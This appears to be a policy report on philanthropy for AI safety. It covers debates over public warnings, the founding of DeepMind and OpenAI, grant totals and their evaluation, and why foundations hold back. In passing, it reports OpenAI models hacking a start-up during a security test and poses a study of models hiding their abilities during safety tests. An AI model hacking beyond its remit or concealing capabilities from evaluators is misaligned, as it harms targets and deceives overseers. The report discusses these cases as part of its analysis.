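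Swoboda and colleagues answer that international summits naturally focus on global dangers, much as climate summits prioritise warming over air pollution. This explains the organisers' choice, but sessions on extinction still leave less time to discuss discrimination. Nobody has shown that a different agenda would have led to more protection for people harmed by AI.

An experiment found no such trade-off among individuals, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. The distraction claim is therefore most plausible for things of fixed size, such as a summit's timetable or a foundation's annual budget, and much less plausible for public concern, which can grow.

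### Whether warnings speed up AI development

People who are warned that AI could soon overpower humanity also hear that such AI is possible. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) notes that the claim that AI of this kind is close was a major part of SpaceX's pitch to investors in 2026. Some people who hear the warning may decide to build such AI, either for profit or to prevent someone worse from controlling it. The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI is the main evidence for this objection to public warnings.

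In 2010 Demis Hassabis and two colleagues were looking for money to build AGI, and few investors were interested. Yudkowsky, who was already writing about its dangers, introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) reported in *Ego, fear and money* that Thiel and his venture capital firm agreed to invest £1.4 million. DeepMind's founders believed that their understanding of the risks made them the right people to build the technology.

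About two years later Hassabis visited Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars as a refuge from disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology. Jaan Tallinn's fund also invested and ended up with about 1% of the company, according to a correction posted under *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*.

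Google then bought DeepMind for $650 million. The founders had turned down a bigger payout from Facebook, which would not accept their conditions of no military use and an independent ethics board. The sale left Musk with no say in the company. At his birthday party in July 2015, he quarrelled with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Musk later called the insult the last straw, and OpenAI began before the end of the year.

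Musk told much the same story in court in April 2026. *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026) reports that he said he had wanted an open-source non-profit as a counterpoint to Google because Page did not care enough about safety. This account of his motives suited his case, since he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. A jury later found he had sued too late.

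Emails from 2015 are better evidence, because nobody wrote them for a trial. *OpenAI email archives*, a compilation of messages released in the lawsuit, includes one that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, sent to Musk on 25 May, weeks before the party. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought almost certainly not. In that case, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. A month later he proposed that a foundation own the technology and five people govern it: Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself.

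The quarrel with Page therefore can't have been the origin of the idea, though it may have made Musk keener on it. Fear of a rival continued after the founding. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that OpenAI's other leaders wrote that Musk worried Hassabis, who had first alarmed him about superintelligence, could create an "AGI dictatorship".

It is hard to tell how much of this the warnings caused. Thiel's investment is the weakest example. According to *Book review*, an essay on the DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, he liked the company partly because backing it was a contrarian bet, and he had stopped investing by late 2012, when AI had become expensive and mainstream. Yudkowsky's social circle gave DeepMind a useful introduction, but this doesn't mean his warnings persuaded Thiel to invest.

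The link is stronger for OpenAI. Musk says he gave it $38 million and that it would not exist without him, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million* (2026). OpenAI (2024) put his contribution at less than $45 million and other donors' at more than $90 million, so he supplied under a third of the non-profit's donations. But he also recruited people, including the researcher Ilya Sutskever, and early money and a famous name can matter more than his share of donations suggests. Ambition may have motivated Musk as much as fear did. Readers who discussed the emails suspected that he would have found a reason to build AI himself whatever Page had said.

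Big companies were also entering the field for ordinary commercial reasons. In 2012 Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid in an auction for Hinton and two of his students, which Google won with $44 million. AI would probably have advanced quickly without any warnings. But fear of AI was one reason for creating OpenAI, whose release of ChatGPT set off the current boom. This complicates Swoboda and colleagues' suggestion that ChatGPT, rather than talk of existential risk, drove the investment. In 2021 about 15 people who had left OpenAI, unhappy with its commercial direction, founded a third laboratory, Anthropic. Musk said in July 2026 that his support for OpenAI had ended up accelerating the race, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

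Almost all of these conversations were private. Hassabis alarmed Musk over lunch, Musk argued with Page beside a fire pit, and Altman made his proposal by email. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which both Musk and Altman had read, was the main public warning. The episode gives foundations at least as much reason to be careful with private warnings as with public ones, because private warnings tend to reach people rich enough to build advanced AI, whereas an ordinary newspaper reader who becomes afraid of AI can't start a laboratory.

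Much of the argument in Altman's email also depends on his belief that nobody could stop AI. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous has a reason to support controls if they believe it can be controlled, but a reason to join in developing it if they believe it is inevitable. A public warning is therefore less likely to intensify the race if it comes with a believable way to restrain every developer at once.

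Investors would learn little from another public warning in 2026, when AI companies are already among the most valuable in the world. Warnings may influence governments more, since a minister who hears that AI could decide the balance of power may want their country to have it before a rival does. Swoboda and colleagues report that a 2023 editorial in *Nature* criticised talk of AI doom for this reason.

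### False alarms

One objection to warning the public is that people who hear repeated warnings of a disaster that never comes may ignore a later warning that is correct. Warnings about overpopulation in the 1960s are a common example. The objection holds only if people remember the earlier warnings, count them as failures and hold them against whoever warns them next.

Scientists who warn of an AI catastrophe should lose little credibility if none occurs, unless they said it was very likely. Suppose a scientist says there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years, and a listener thinks it equally likely that the scientist is right or that there is no danger at all. After ten safe years, the listener should still give the scientist a 47% chance of having been right, because a safe decade was likely either way. The calculation is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1). If the scientist had said 90%,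 the chance would fall to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 1), or about 9%.

Real audiences don't reason like this, and headlines often drop the percentage. A campaign that says "AI could kill us all" may lose as much trust as one that gave a date. Speakers can reduce the damage by publishing exact forecasts, including some about smaller events that can soon be checked, such as whether a model will pass a particular hacking test. A good record on those gives people some reason to listen to warnings about the larger danger.

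Staying silent can also damage a foundation's credibility. If an accident happened and the public learned that the foundation had known of the danger and chosen not to mention it, the foundation would struggle to win trust for its next proposal.

### Party politics

Once a political party adopts a cause, supporters of the other party may reject it without looking at the evidence. Officials who would have helped in private then have to oppose it in public. This especially worries AI safety funders because their plans need to survive changes of government. President Trump's dismissal of the warnings in September 2026 gave them more reason to worry.

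Avoiding publicity would delay the political split, perhaps usefully, but would not prevent it. The objection assumes that publicity causes the split, but regulating AI would cost very rich companies money, and they can look for allies in either party as soon as someone proposes a law.

AI also doesn't yet divide people neatly by party. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, describes a growing consensus across the political spectrum against the harms AI already does, with bans on AI in classrooms and mass opposition to data centres. California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk in a state that Democrats control.

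Funders can lower the risk of polarisation by supporting speakers whom different audiences trust, including religious leaders, trade unionists and conservatives. This works better before one party has claimed the issue, so the risk can be a reason to start a broad campaign early as well as a reason to avoid one.

### Details that help people do harm

An information hazard is true information that is dangerous to spread. Swoboda and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which researchers showed how easily an AI system for designing medicines could be used to design chemical weapons. The system produced thousands of candidates, some potentially deadlier than known weapons. Publishing the result gave a striking warning, but it also showed would-be poisoners that the method works.

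A detail is hazardous if it reaches someone who wants to do harm, doesn't already know it and couldn't easily find it elsewhere. Instructions for making a pathogen could meet these conditions, but the general claim that AI might help terrorists make one almost certainly doesn't, because newspapers have reported it for years.

In most cases a charity can tell the public that a danger exists and give the technical details only to officials and the company concerned. But outsiders can't check evidence they haven't seen, which makes the warning easy to dismiss as hype. One remedy is to let independent experts with no stake in the company examine the secret evidence and publish their conclusion.

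The objection hardly applies to other subjects. Nobody becomes more dangerous by learning that a hiring program discriminates against women, or that a company's safety team has lost half its staff.

### How the message and the speaker change the case

Warnings about present harms avoid most of these problems. Victims can testify and researchers can measure the harm, so a false alarm is unlikely. Warnings about catastrophe face nearly every objection, but the reasons for giving them are also stronger, because the potential harm is greater and the public can't discover the danger from experience.

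A warning about both present harms and existential risk can answer the distraction claim if it comes with a proposal that would help against both. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp suggest that human rights violations can weaken democracy, and that a weakened democracy may be unable to cooperate against larger threats. But the priorities don't always coincide. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which makes sense for present harms but would do little to prevent a catastrophe if some accounts of existential risk are right.

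How much a listener can learn from a warning depends partly on who gives it. Hinton gave up a job at Google to speak freely, which is evidence that he believed what he said, though not that he was right. A scientist who depends on an AI company for money or computing power has more reason to be tactful.

Company leaders know the most about their own systems, but they also have the most obvious conflict of interest. Hassabis, who now runs Google DeepMind, has warned of a "race to the bottom" among leading laboratories and called for "smart regulation", according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). When OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked a start-up during a security test, some observers noted that a company preparing to sell shares benefits from making its tools seem powerful, as MyJoyOnline reported in *'Let's enjoy the ride' says Elon Musk, as AI fears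 mount*. In September, after Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, Lennard argued that talk of existential risk was a convenient way to avoid addressing known harms.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp explain why a distant catastrophe might suit a company. If AI stays under control, the company keeps its profits, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. Swoboda and colleagues think warning of catastrophe would be a risky strategy, because politicians who believe the warning may regulate the company now. Lennard herself notes that AI stocks fell during the September warnings, which is some evidence that the warnings were poor advertising, at least in the short term. The best way to judge a company's warning is to look at what the company asks for. The warning is much more credible if the company asks for binding rules that would delay its own next model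 than if it asks for the public's trust.

A charity has no product to sell and can criticise a company without risking a contract. But it needs donations, and frightening letters may raise more money than measured ones. Some of its donors may also own shares in AI companies. A foundation that wants the public to believe a charity it funds should therefore publish the grant, leave the charity free to criticise companies the foundation has invested in, and accept that it will sometimes dislike what the charity says.

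## What grant records show about the money and its results

Many large funders publish their grants, so outsiders can estimate the total and see who receives the money. Finding out what the money achieved is much harder, because most of the evidence comes from the funders.

### How much money there is

In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and helping new organisations to start). It committed $351 million in 2025 and another $352 million in August 2026 alone, when it expected to pass $1 billion for the year. Its chief executive, Berger, had written in its annual letter the previous March that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

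These figures are commitments, which grantees may spend over several years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, will receive $68 million over three years, and Redwood Research will receive more than $70 million over two. The amount of work has therefore probably grown more slowly than the yearly totals.

Coefficient Giving's estimate that climate philanthropy was about 20 times larger than AI safety philanthropy is now out of date because AI safety funding has grown. The estimate implies that all donors together gave AI safety between $450 million and $750 million in 2024. If climate giving has stayed between $9 billion and $15 billion a year, Coefficient Giving's $1 billion alone would bring the ratio down to between 9 and 15, and other donors' grants would lower it further. AI safety still receives far less than climate change.

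Other AI safety funders are much smaller. Jaan Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), where twelve people reviewed applications and recommended grants in 2025. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) put the expected total at $34.92 million, most of it for AI. SFF planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026 and to announce its recommendations in the autumn. Even $40 million would be only about 4% of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit that year.

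Humanity AI, a coalition of public-interest AI funders, has pledged $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year. It announced its first pooled grants in May 2026. According to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, the coalition gave $8 million of the $18 million to 12 organisations and set aside the other $10 million for a later open call. The $8 million awarded from the pool was less than 2% of the pledge.

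The members also make their own grants. The MacArthur Foundation, for example, gave $10 million to projects that fit the coalition's priorities. It describes the $500 million as new investment, but outsiders can't tell how much the ten foundations would have spent on these subjects anyway.

The Hewlett Foundation, a large general-purpose foundation in California, came to the subject through national security. It announced $10 million of exploratory grants in February 2026 and said in July that it aimed to give $100 million through 2031 (Hewlett Foundation, 2026). Both sums cover biotechnology and quantum computing as well as AI. It made major grants to a laboratory at Stanford's Hoover Institution that tries to anticipate technological surprises, and to one at Vanderbilt University that works on defences against deepfakes.

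Some groups receive money from both kinds of funder. Hewlett and Coefficient Giving both support RAND, and Hewlett supports the AI Now Institute, an AI industry critic that Humanity AI also funds.

### Research, policy and public communication

Coefficient Giving's totals don't show how much it spends on public communication. The large grants it named in 2026 were mainly for research. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution will work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The grant nearly equals everything Coefficient Giving committed to this work in 2024.

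It also gave $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Together with the money for Redwood and Epoch, these grants come to more than $300 million. None of them pays for a public campaign, though Epoch does inform the public through newspapers that use its data.

Technical research has also grown faster than the rest. Its share of the AI safety, security and fieldbuilding total rose from about 27% in 2024 to 45% in 2025, assuming Coefficient Giving counted both figures the same way. The remainder grew too, from about $122 million to $194 million. Coefficient Giving does not list policy in that total, although it has a team working on AI policy in Washington, so these figures can't be used to compare research with policy.

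The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that over the past decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The money helped train people who went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Donors only recently began paying for social media videos, so for most of the field's history they mainly followed the quiet approach that Karnofsky favoured in 2016.

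Humanity AI's first $8 million is easier to sort, because the coalition stated the purpose of every grant. The largest, $3 million, supports AI Civics, a project led by the research institute Data & Society. The project will host discussions in libraries across the United States about how communities can influence the use of AI. Ten other organisations received $500,000 each. One is the Pulitzer Center, which trains and supports journalists. The AI Now Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology will use their grants for policy research and advocacy.

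Some grants have more than one purpose. The Council on Foreign Relations, for instance, will both produce policy analysis and promote public discussion. Even so, public engagement clearly takes a larger share of Humanity AI's pooled grants than of the large grants Coefficient Giving named. But a discussion in a library may not warn people about AI, and may leave them more hopeful about it.

### Why critics' totals are larger

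Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI. Fortune (2025) reported her finding that a few donors linked to effective altruism had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk. The donors included Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, cited her research when he argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

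In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a new total of nearly $3 billion, which combined past grants, transfers between organisations and projections of future giving. This total may be far from the amount that donors have spent, though readers could easily mistake it for that amount.

Adding up grants can overstate total spending because money passed from one organisation to another is counted more than once. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a fund, the fund passes $8 million to a training organisation, and that organisation awards $1 million to researchers. The donor has spent $10 million, but the three payments add up to $19 million. Money moves through the field in this way. For example, Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety and began making its own grants in 2026.

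Projected funding may never arrive, because donors may change their minds or lose their money. The table adds up funders' main published figures to illustrate how much of a large total can consist of plans. It does not reconstruct Weiss-Blatt's method.

| Funder | Period | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2024 and 2025 | $519 million | Commitments |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026 | $1 billion | Forecast, partly committed |
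| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $35 million | Expected grants from a completed round |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2026 | $30 million | Middle of an estimated range |
| Humanity AI | Five years | $500 million | Pledge |
| Hewlett Foundation | 2026 | $10 million | Exploratory grants |
| Hewlett Foundation | To 2031 | $100 million | Target |
| **Total** | | **About $2.2 billion** | |

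Only about $564 million of this, or a quarter, comes from completed grant rounds and earlier commitments. Adding the $352 million that Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026 raises the share to about 42%. The total also combines money from funders who disagree about which harms matter, and it includes some money for biotechnology and quantum computing.

Another critical report, by the Bull Moose Project, gave much higher figures. It said a network around Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a commentary on the New York Post's coverage of that report, calls the coverage deceptive. According to the Post, the network gave $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion, to political candidates, AI safety organisations and "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors.

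Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, but only about a third went to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. The total also includes grants for malaria vaccines, housing campaigns and better conditions for farm animals, so it is a poor guide to spending on AI.

Despite these problems, Weiss-Blatt is right that a few donors pay for much of the field, as Coefficient Giving itself acknowledges. But Sacks's conclusion that donors manufactured public distrust doesn't follow from the size of the total. To support it, he would need to separate the money for publicity from the money for research, and then show that the publicity changed people's minds.

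### What the grants bought

Coefficient Giving's list of successes includes several projects that others now use. It helped pay for Cybench, a set of hacking tests, and LAB-Bench, which evaluators use to check new models for biological risks. The UK government and the 2025 International AI Safety Report have cited data from Epoch, one of its grantees. Another grantee, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compiles data on AI investment and computer chips for officials and journalists.

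The UK AI Security Institute has taken up the kind of technical work that Redwood pioneered. Another grantee, Theorem, began as a research non-profit and became a start-up. It develops ways to prove mathematically that AI-written code does what it should.

These products are useful, and their adoption by outsiders is better evidence than a funder's praise. But a government can cite a data set without changing any decision because of it. Coefficient Giving also chose the examples to persuade other donors to join it, and did not list failed grants alongside them.

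A benchmark matters if someone acts on the result, so the best evidence would be a case in which a company ran Cybench or LAB-Bench, got a worrying score, and then delayed a model or added a safeguard it would otherwise have left out. The evidence would be stronger still if attackers later tried and failed to get past that safeguard. Without such cases, outsiders know that companies and institutes measure the danger, but not whether measuring it has made anyone safer.

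For Epoch, the equivalent would be a law or company policy that changed because of its data. A researcher could check this by interviewing the officials who wrote the rule and reading earlier drafts. This would show that the grant had influenced a decision, but not that the rule had reduced the risk.

Training programmes are easier to evaluate. MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. Many would probably have found jobs in AI safety without the programme, though, because applicants already want to work in the field and MATS accepts only 4% to 7% of them.

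A fairer test would compare the people MATS only just accepted with those it only just rejected. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second ended up in the field, the programme would have raised the share by about 20 percentage points. At that acceptance rate, a cohort of 100 would come from about 1,400 to 2,500 applicants, so there should be plenty of narrowly rejected applicants to track.

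Such a study would still not show whether the graduates reduced the danger. Some of them work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where safety research can also make models more useful and easier to sell. BlueDot's figure of more than 4,500 people on its courses is even weaker evidence, because people can enrol without finishing a course or changing careers.

Evaluation may become harder as grants get larger and approvals get faster. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it, and Tsimerman's institute received approval 12 days after the first conversation. Quick decisions make sense if advanced AI is only a few years away, but they leave less time to find out whether a project could backfire.

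### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's most disputed grant went to OpenAI. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced that it would give the laboratory, then a small non-profit, $10 million a year for three years. As part of the deal, Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and took joint responsibility for overseeing its work on safety and governance. The funder said it expected the main benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the extra research its money would fund.

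It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. The Amodeis later left and co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky gave up his board seat in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board.

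Defenders of the grant say OpenAI would have grown without it. Its founders were rich and well connected, and Microsoft's first investment was more than 30 times the size of the grant. On this view, the grant hardly affected the speed of AI development, but it gave someone worried about catastrophic risk a say in how an important laboratory behaved. It may also have helped OpenAI's safety researchers win support inside the organisation.

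Critics think Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI helped start the race that the funder feared. Judging by OpenAI's own figures, its non-profit received roughly $135 million in donations, more than a fifth of it from this grant. The grant also covered the period when Musk left the board and stopped giving, and other donors might not have replaced the money. A leading safety funder's endorsement and presence on the board may also have made researchers worried about AI more comfortable taking jobs at OpenAI.

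Open Philanthropy paid for influence over safety and governance, so its defenders need to identify decisions that Karnofsky changed. There is little public evidence of any. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the dismissal last. Toner, one of those directors, might also have joined the board without the grant.

The case for serious harm is also unproven. Microsoft's money paid for far more computing power than Open Philanthropy's did, and Microsoft might have invested even without Open Philanthropy's support. The 2017 endorsement could have had a large effect on recruitment, but nobody can test what would have happened without it.

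Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI probably did less to speed up AI than its harshest critics think, and bought less influence than Open Philanthropy hoped. Funders still disagree about its net effect, and by the earlier break-even calculation, a grant that is as likely to backfire as to help isn't worth making. That is a reason for funders to be especially careful about paying AI developers, though it doesn't prove that the grant was a mistake when Open Philanthropy made it.

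### Money from AI companies

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at a valuation that an Associated Press story on KQED put at $1.5 trillion. At that price, the 5% of its shares the company has promised to its Public Benefit Fund would be worth $75 billion, more than four times the Ford Foundation's endowment. The co-founders have also made separate personal pledges, which are not legally binding.

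Much of this money may never reach independent AI safety groups. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic will wholly own the fund and does not plan to use its shares for lobbying or political giving. The company named AI's effects on jobs as one possible use and says that much of its safety research will continue in-house. Because Anthropic will own the fund, a group that wanted to investigate the company would have reason to look for another donor.

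The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI. Olson values that stake at about $130 billion, which implies OpenAI is worth $500 billion. Another estimate of the stake is about $220 billion, based on a company value of around $850 billion. In the Asterisk debate, Reich said the foundation had pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, which is less than 1% of even the lower estimate.

Reich also warned that the foundation could legally meet its pledge by moving the money into a donor-advised fund, an account that gives a donor the full tax benefit at once but sets no deadline for passing the money on to charities. Berger doubted that the foundation would do this. He expects well under half of the new AI wealth to follow advice from organisations like his, so the new money could make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving.

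Philanthropic money tied to the value of AI companies could make the AI safety field more dependent on those companies. Berger said his estimate of $400 billion in philanthropic assets rests on the value of two potentially volatile companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes independent scrutiny of advanced AI as becoming a "derivative" of those valuations, a term for financial contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. If Anthropic's shares lost half their value, its $75 billion fund would shrink to $37.5 billion.

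How much this matters depends on why the shares fall. If the shares fall because AI turns out less capable than investors expected, the need for safety work may fall too. If they fall because an AI system causes a disaster, safety groups could lose money just when governments most need their help. Even if prices never fall, safety groups have a conflict of interest, because persuading governments to slow AI development could reduce their own donors' wealth.

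Donors can weaken the link by selling shares as soon as they are allowed to and moving the proceeds into other investments. They can also commit money for several years at a time. A three-year grant, for example, gives Epoch some protection from a fall in the market if the donor has set the cash aside.

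## Why many foundations stay out

Apart from a few specialist funders, foundations have given little for work on the harms of AI. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025), only a tiny share of philanthropy goes to the governance of technology. It is hard to establish why the other foundations hold back, because they seldom explain the grants they don't make.

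The best survey is only indirect evidence. In spring 2025 the Center for Effective Philanthropy, a US research group, invited the heads of 770 American foundations that each gave away at least $5 million a year to take a survey about AI. Of these, 215 (28%) replied, and they may have been more interested in AI than those who didn't. *AI with Purpose* (Smith Arrillaga, Grundhoefer and Im, 2025) reports that 90% gave their grantees no "AI implementation support", meaning money or other help to adopt AI. Of the 129 leaders who explained why, a little over a third said grantees hadn't asked, about 30% said it didn't fit their foundation, and a quarter hadn't considered it or didn't know where to start.

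These answers are about helping charities use AI, and a foundation could fund that without funding research on AI's dangers, or the reverse. But the answers show how foundations deal with an unfamiliar subject, and some of the same obstacles probably apply to funding that research.

Smith Arrillaga and colleagues also cite an estimate that US foundations gave $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. Coefficient Giving alone committed more than that to AI safety in 2025.

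### AI falls outside the programme areas

A foundation normally divides its budget among programmes, such as education or the arts, and its staff look for grants that fit one of them. Work on catastrophic AI risk doesn't obviously fit any. An education officer who wanted to fund it would have to take the money from grants to schools, and a new programme needs a budget, the trustees' approval and often a new member of staff.

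Many foundations also wait for grantees to raise a subject. "We are responsive to grantee priorities and requests," one leader told the Center for Effective Philanthropy. This is a sensible way to learn what grantees need, but a literacy charity, for example, is unlikely to ask for research on AI-assisted epidemics. Campos and Schiff add that advocates presented climate change and animal welfare as social problems early on, whereas people worried about extreme AI risk presented it mainly as a technical problem. That probably made it easier for foundations to leave the subject to engineers.

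Humanity AI has lowered this barrier for present harms. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025), each member must make grants in at least one of the coalition's five priority areas. The Mellon Foundation and the Doris Duke Charitable Foundation, which support the arts and humanities, can therefore join by funding work to protect artists, without first forming a view on extinction. Hewlett approaches AI through national security, which leaves more room for catastrophic risk because an epidemic or an attack on the power grid is a security problem.

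Mission may also matter less than foundations think. Smith Arrillaga and colleagues found only weak links between the subjects a foundation funds and how it thinks about AI.

### Staff cannot judge the proposals

Suppose a researcher asks for $500,000 to find out whether AI models hide their abilities during safety tests. A programme officer needs to know whether the method could work, whether a company has already done the same research and whether the result might help someone build a more dangerous model. An officer who has spent a career on housing policy can't answer those questions and may not know whom to ask.

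In the Center for Effective Philanthropy's survey, 13% of foundations said none of their staff had a solid understanding of AI, and another 49% said only a few did. The median foundation had nine employees, so hiring a specialist would be a large commitment. Most leaders also said their boards discussed AI only occasionally or never.

The survey report describes how BASTA, a charity that helps first-generation college students find careers, wanted to build an AI career adviser called Seekr. BASTA had to persuade some of its funders, who doubted that they could vet the technology or answer their own boards' questions about it. These funders already knew the charity and its purpose. An applicant they didn't know, with a proposal about deceptive AI models, would presumably have a harder time.

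Foundations can now draw on outside expertise. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety and offers to draw up a list of grants for anyone giving at least $250,000 a year. Longview Philanthropy mainly designs giving strategies for large donors, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. Tyler John, who works at the Effective Institutions Project, wrote *The Foundation Layer*, a donor's guide with an appendix on how to get started and a chapter on why the problem remains neglected "for now". He also manages a fund for donors who want him to choose the grants. The Effective Institutions Project lists its five areas as alignment research, controls on the spread of dangerous capabilities, defences against AI-enabled pandemics, preventing concentrations of power, and training people for such work.

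Most of the outside advisers that foundations rely on for AI expertise already believe that catastrophic AI risk deserves much more money, so a sceptical board may want a second opinion from someone who doesn't. It could pay two or three academics to review a proposal, as science funders do, for a small fraction of the grant.

### Results take longer than a grant

Foundations often make grants for one to three years at a time, and before renewing one, the programme officer has to show the trustees what it achieved. Campos and Schiff observe that foundations and government agencies increasingly ask for logic models (charts that link spending to its intended effects), evaluation plans and randomised trials. A funder can compare the number of flats a homelessness charity promised with the number it provided, but a programme officer has no similar figure to show trustees for work meant to prevent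 a catastrophe.

There is little direct evidence that the difficulty of measuring results keeps foundations out. None of the common reasons in the survey was about measurement, though the survey asked about a kind of grant whose results are easier to see. Foundations also accept vague results in other fields. Schmidt Sciences, founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, has joined the Sorbonne and the Louvre in using AI to study historical paintings, and nobody expects a figure for the social benefit. Measurement is probably a serious obstacle mainly for foundations that run their programmes by numerical targets.

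Such a foundation can set an interim target, for example that a regulator uses a test the foundation funded. It can also begin with exploratory grants, as Hewlett did, which commit it to less and let its staff learn the subject before proposing a full programme.

### Few established organisations to fund

A cautious foundation prefers grantees with audited accounts, an experienced director and several other funders. Many groups working on AI are too new to have these. The foundation's existing grantees are unlikely to fill the gap. Of 437 US non-profits in the same research, only 5% were doing policy or advocacy work on "equitable AI", which the researchers defined as the ethical and fair development and use of the technology.

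AI companies also compete with non-profits for staff. EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI systems make decisions, has an annual budget of less than $3 million. Its head, Stella Biderman, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that employees have tripled or quadrupled their pay by leaving for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. She also turned down a venture capitalist who promised to raise $100 million if EleutherAI gave up its charitable status.

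Funders have asked her, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?" They are afraid that a donation to a charity will turn out to have helped start a company. A foundation can reduce this risk by paying in instalments, limiting the grant to a named project and requiring the grantee to return unspent money if it changes its legal form, but these terms don't stop the researchers from leaving.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, has reviewed applications for Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund three times. He struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, but by 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support (Mowshowitz, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, 2025). Although he worked well beyond the required hours, he couldn't seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb.

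Small staffs at AI safety funders make it harder for other foundations to start funding this work. A newcomer would normally ask an experienced funder what it had found out about an applicant, but that funder may never have assessed the applicant. Good Ventures doesn't accept unsolicited requests, and Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through its own research. A good group that nobody at either organisation knows may therefore approach an outside foundation without a reference.

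### Effective altruism and the collapse of FTX

In 2022 the field seemed to have found a second very large donor in Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX and a well-known supporter of effective altruism. Within months of its launch, his FTX Future Fund had committed about $160 million to work on AI, pandemics and other threats to the long-term future. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund's staff resigned, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

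Groups that had planned around Sam Bankman-Fried's money lost it when FTX collapsed. Longview had hired two specialists to make grants on nuclear weapons and was left with only about $500,000 for them to give away in 2023. Charities that had already received FTX money faced the possibility of having to return it, because under US law a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover gifts made before the collapse, even from recipients who knew nothing about the fraud. A foundation considering a grant to one of these charities had to ask whether its money might, in effect, end up with FTX's creditors.

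The damage to the field's reputation is harder to measure. Cari Tuna told Forbes India's *Change agents* that she prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label" of effective altruism. That suggests she sees the label as a handicap, but she has funded the movement's causes for more than a decade, so her preference doesn't explain why other donors stayed away. The common reasons that Smith Arrillaga and colleagues report don't include effective altruism or FTX.

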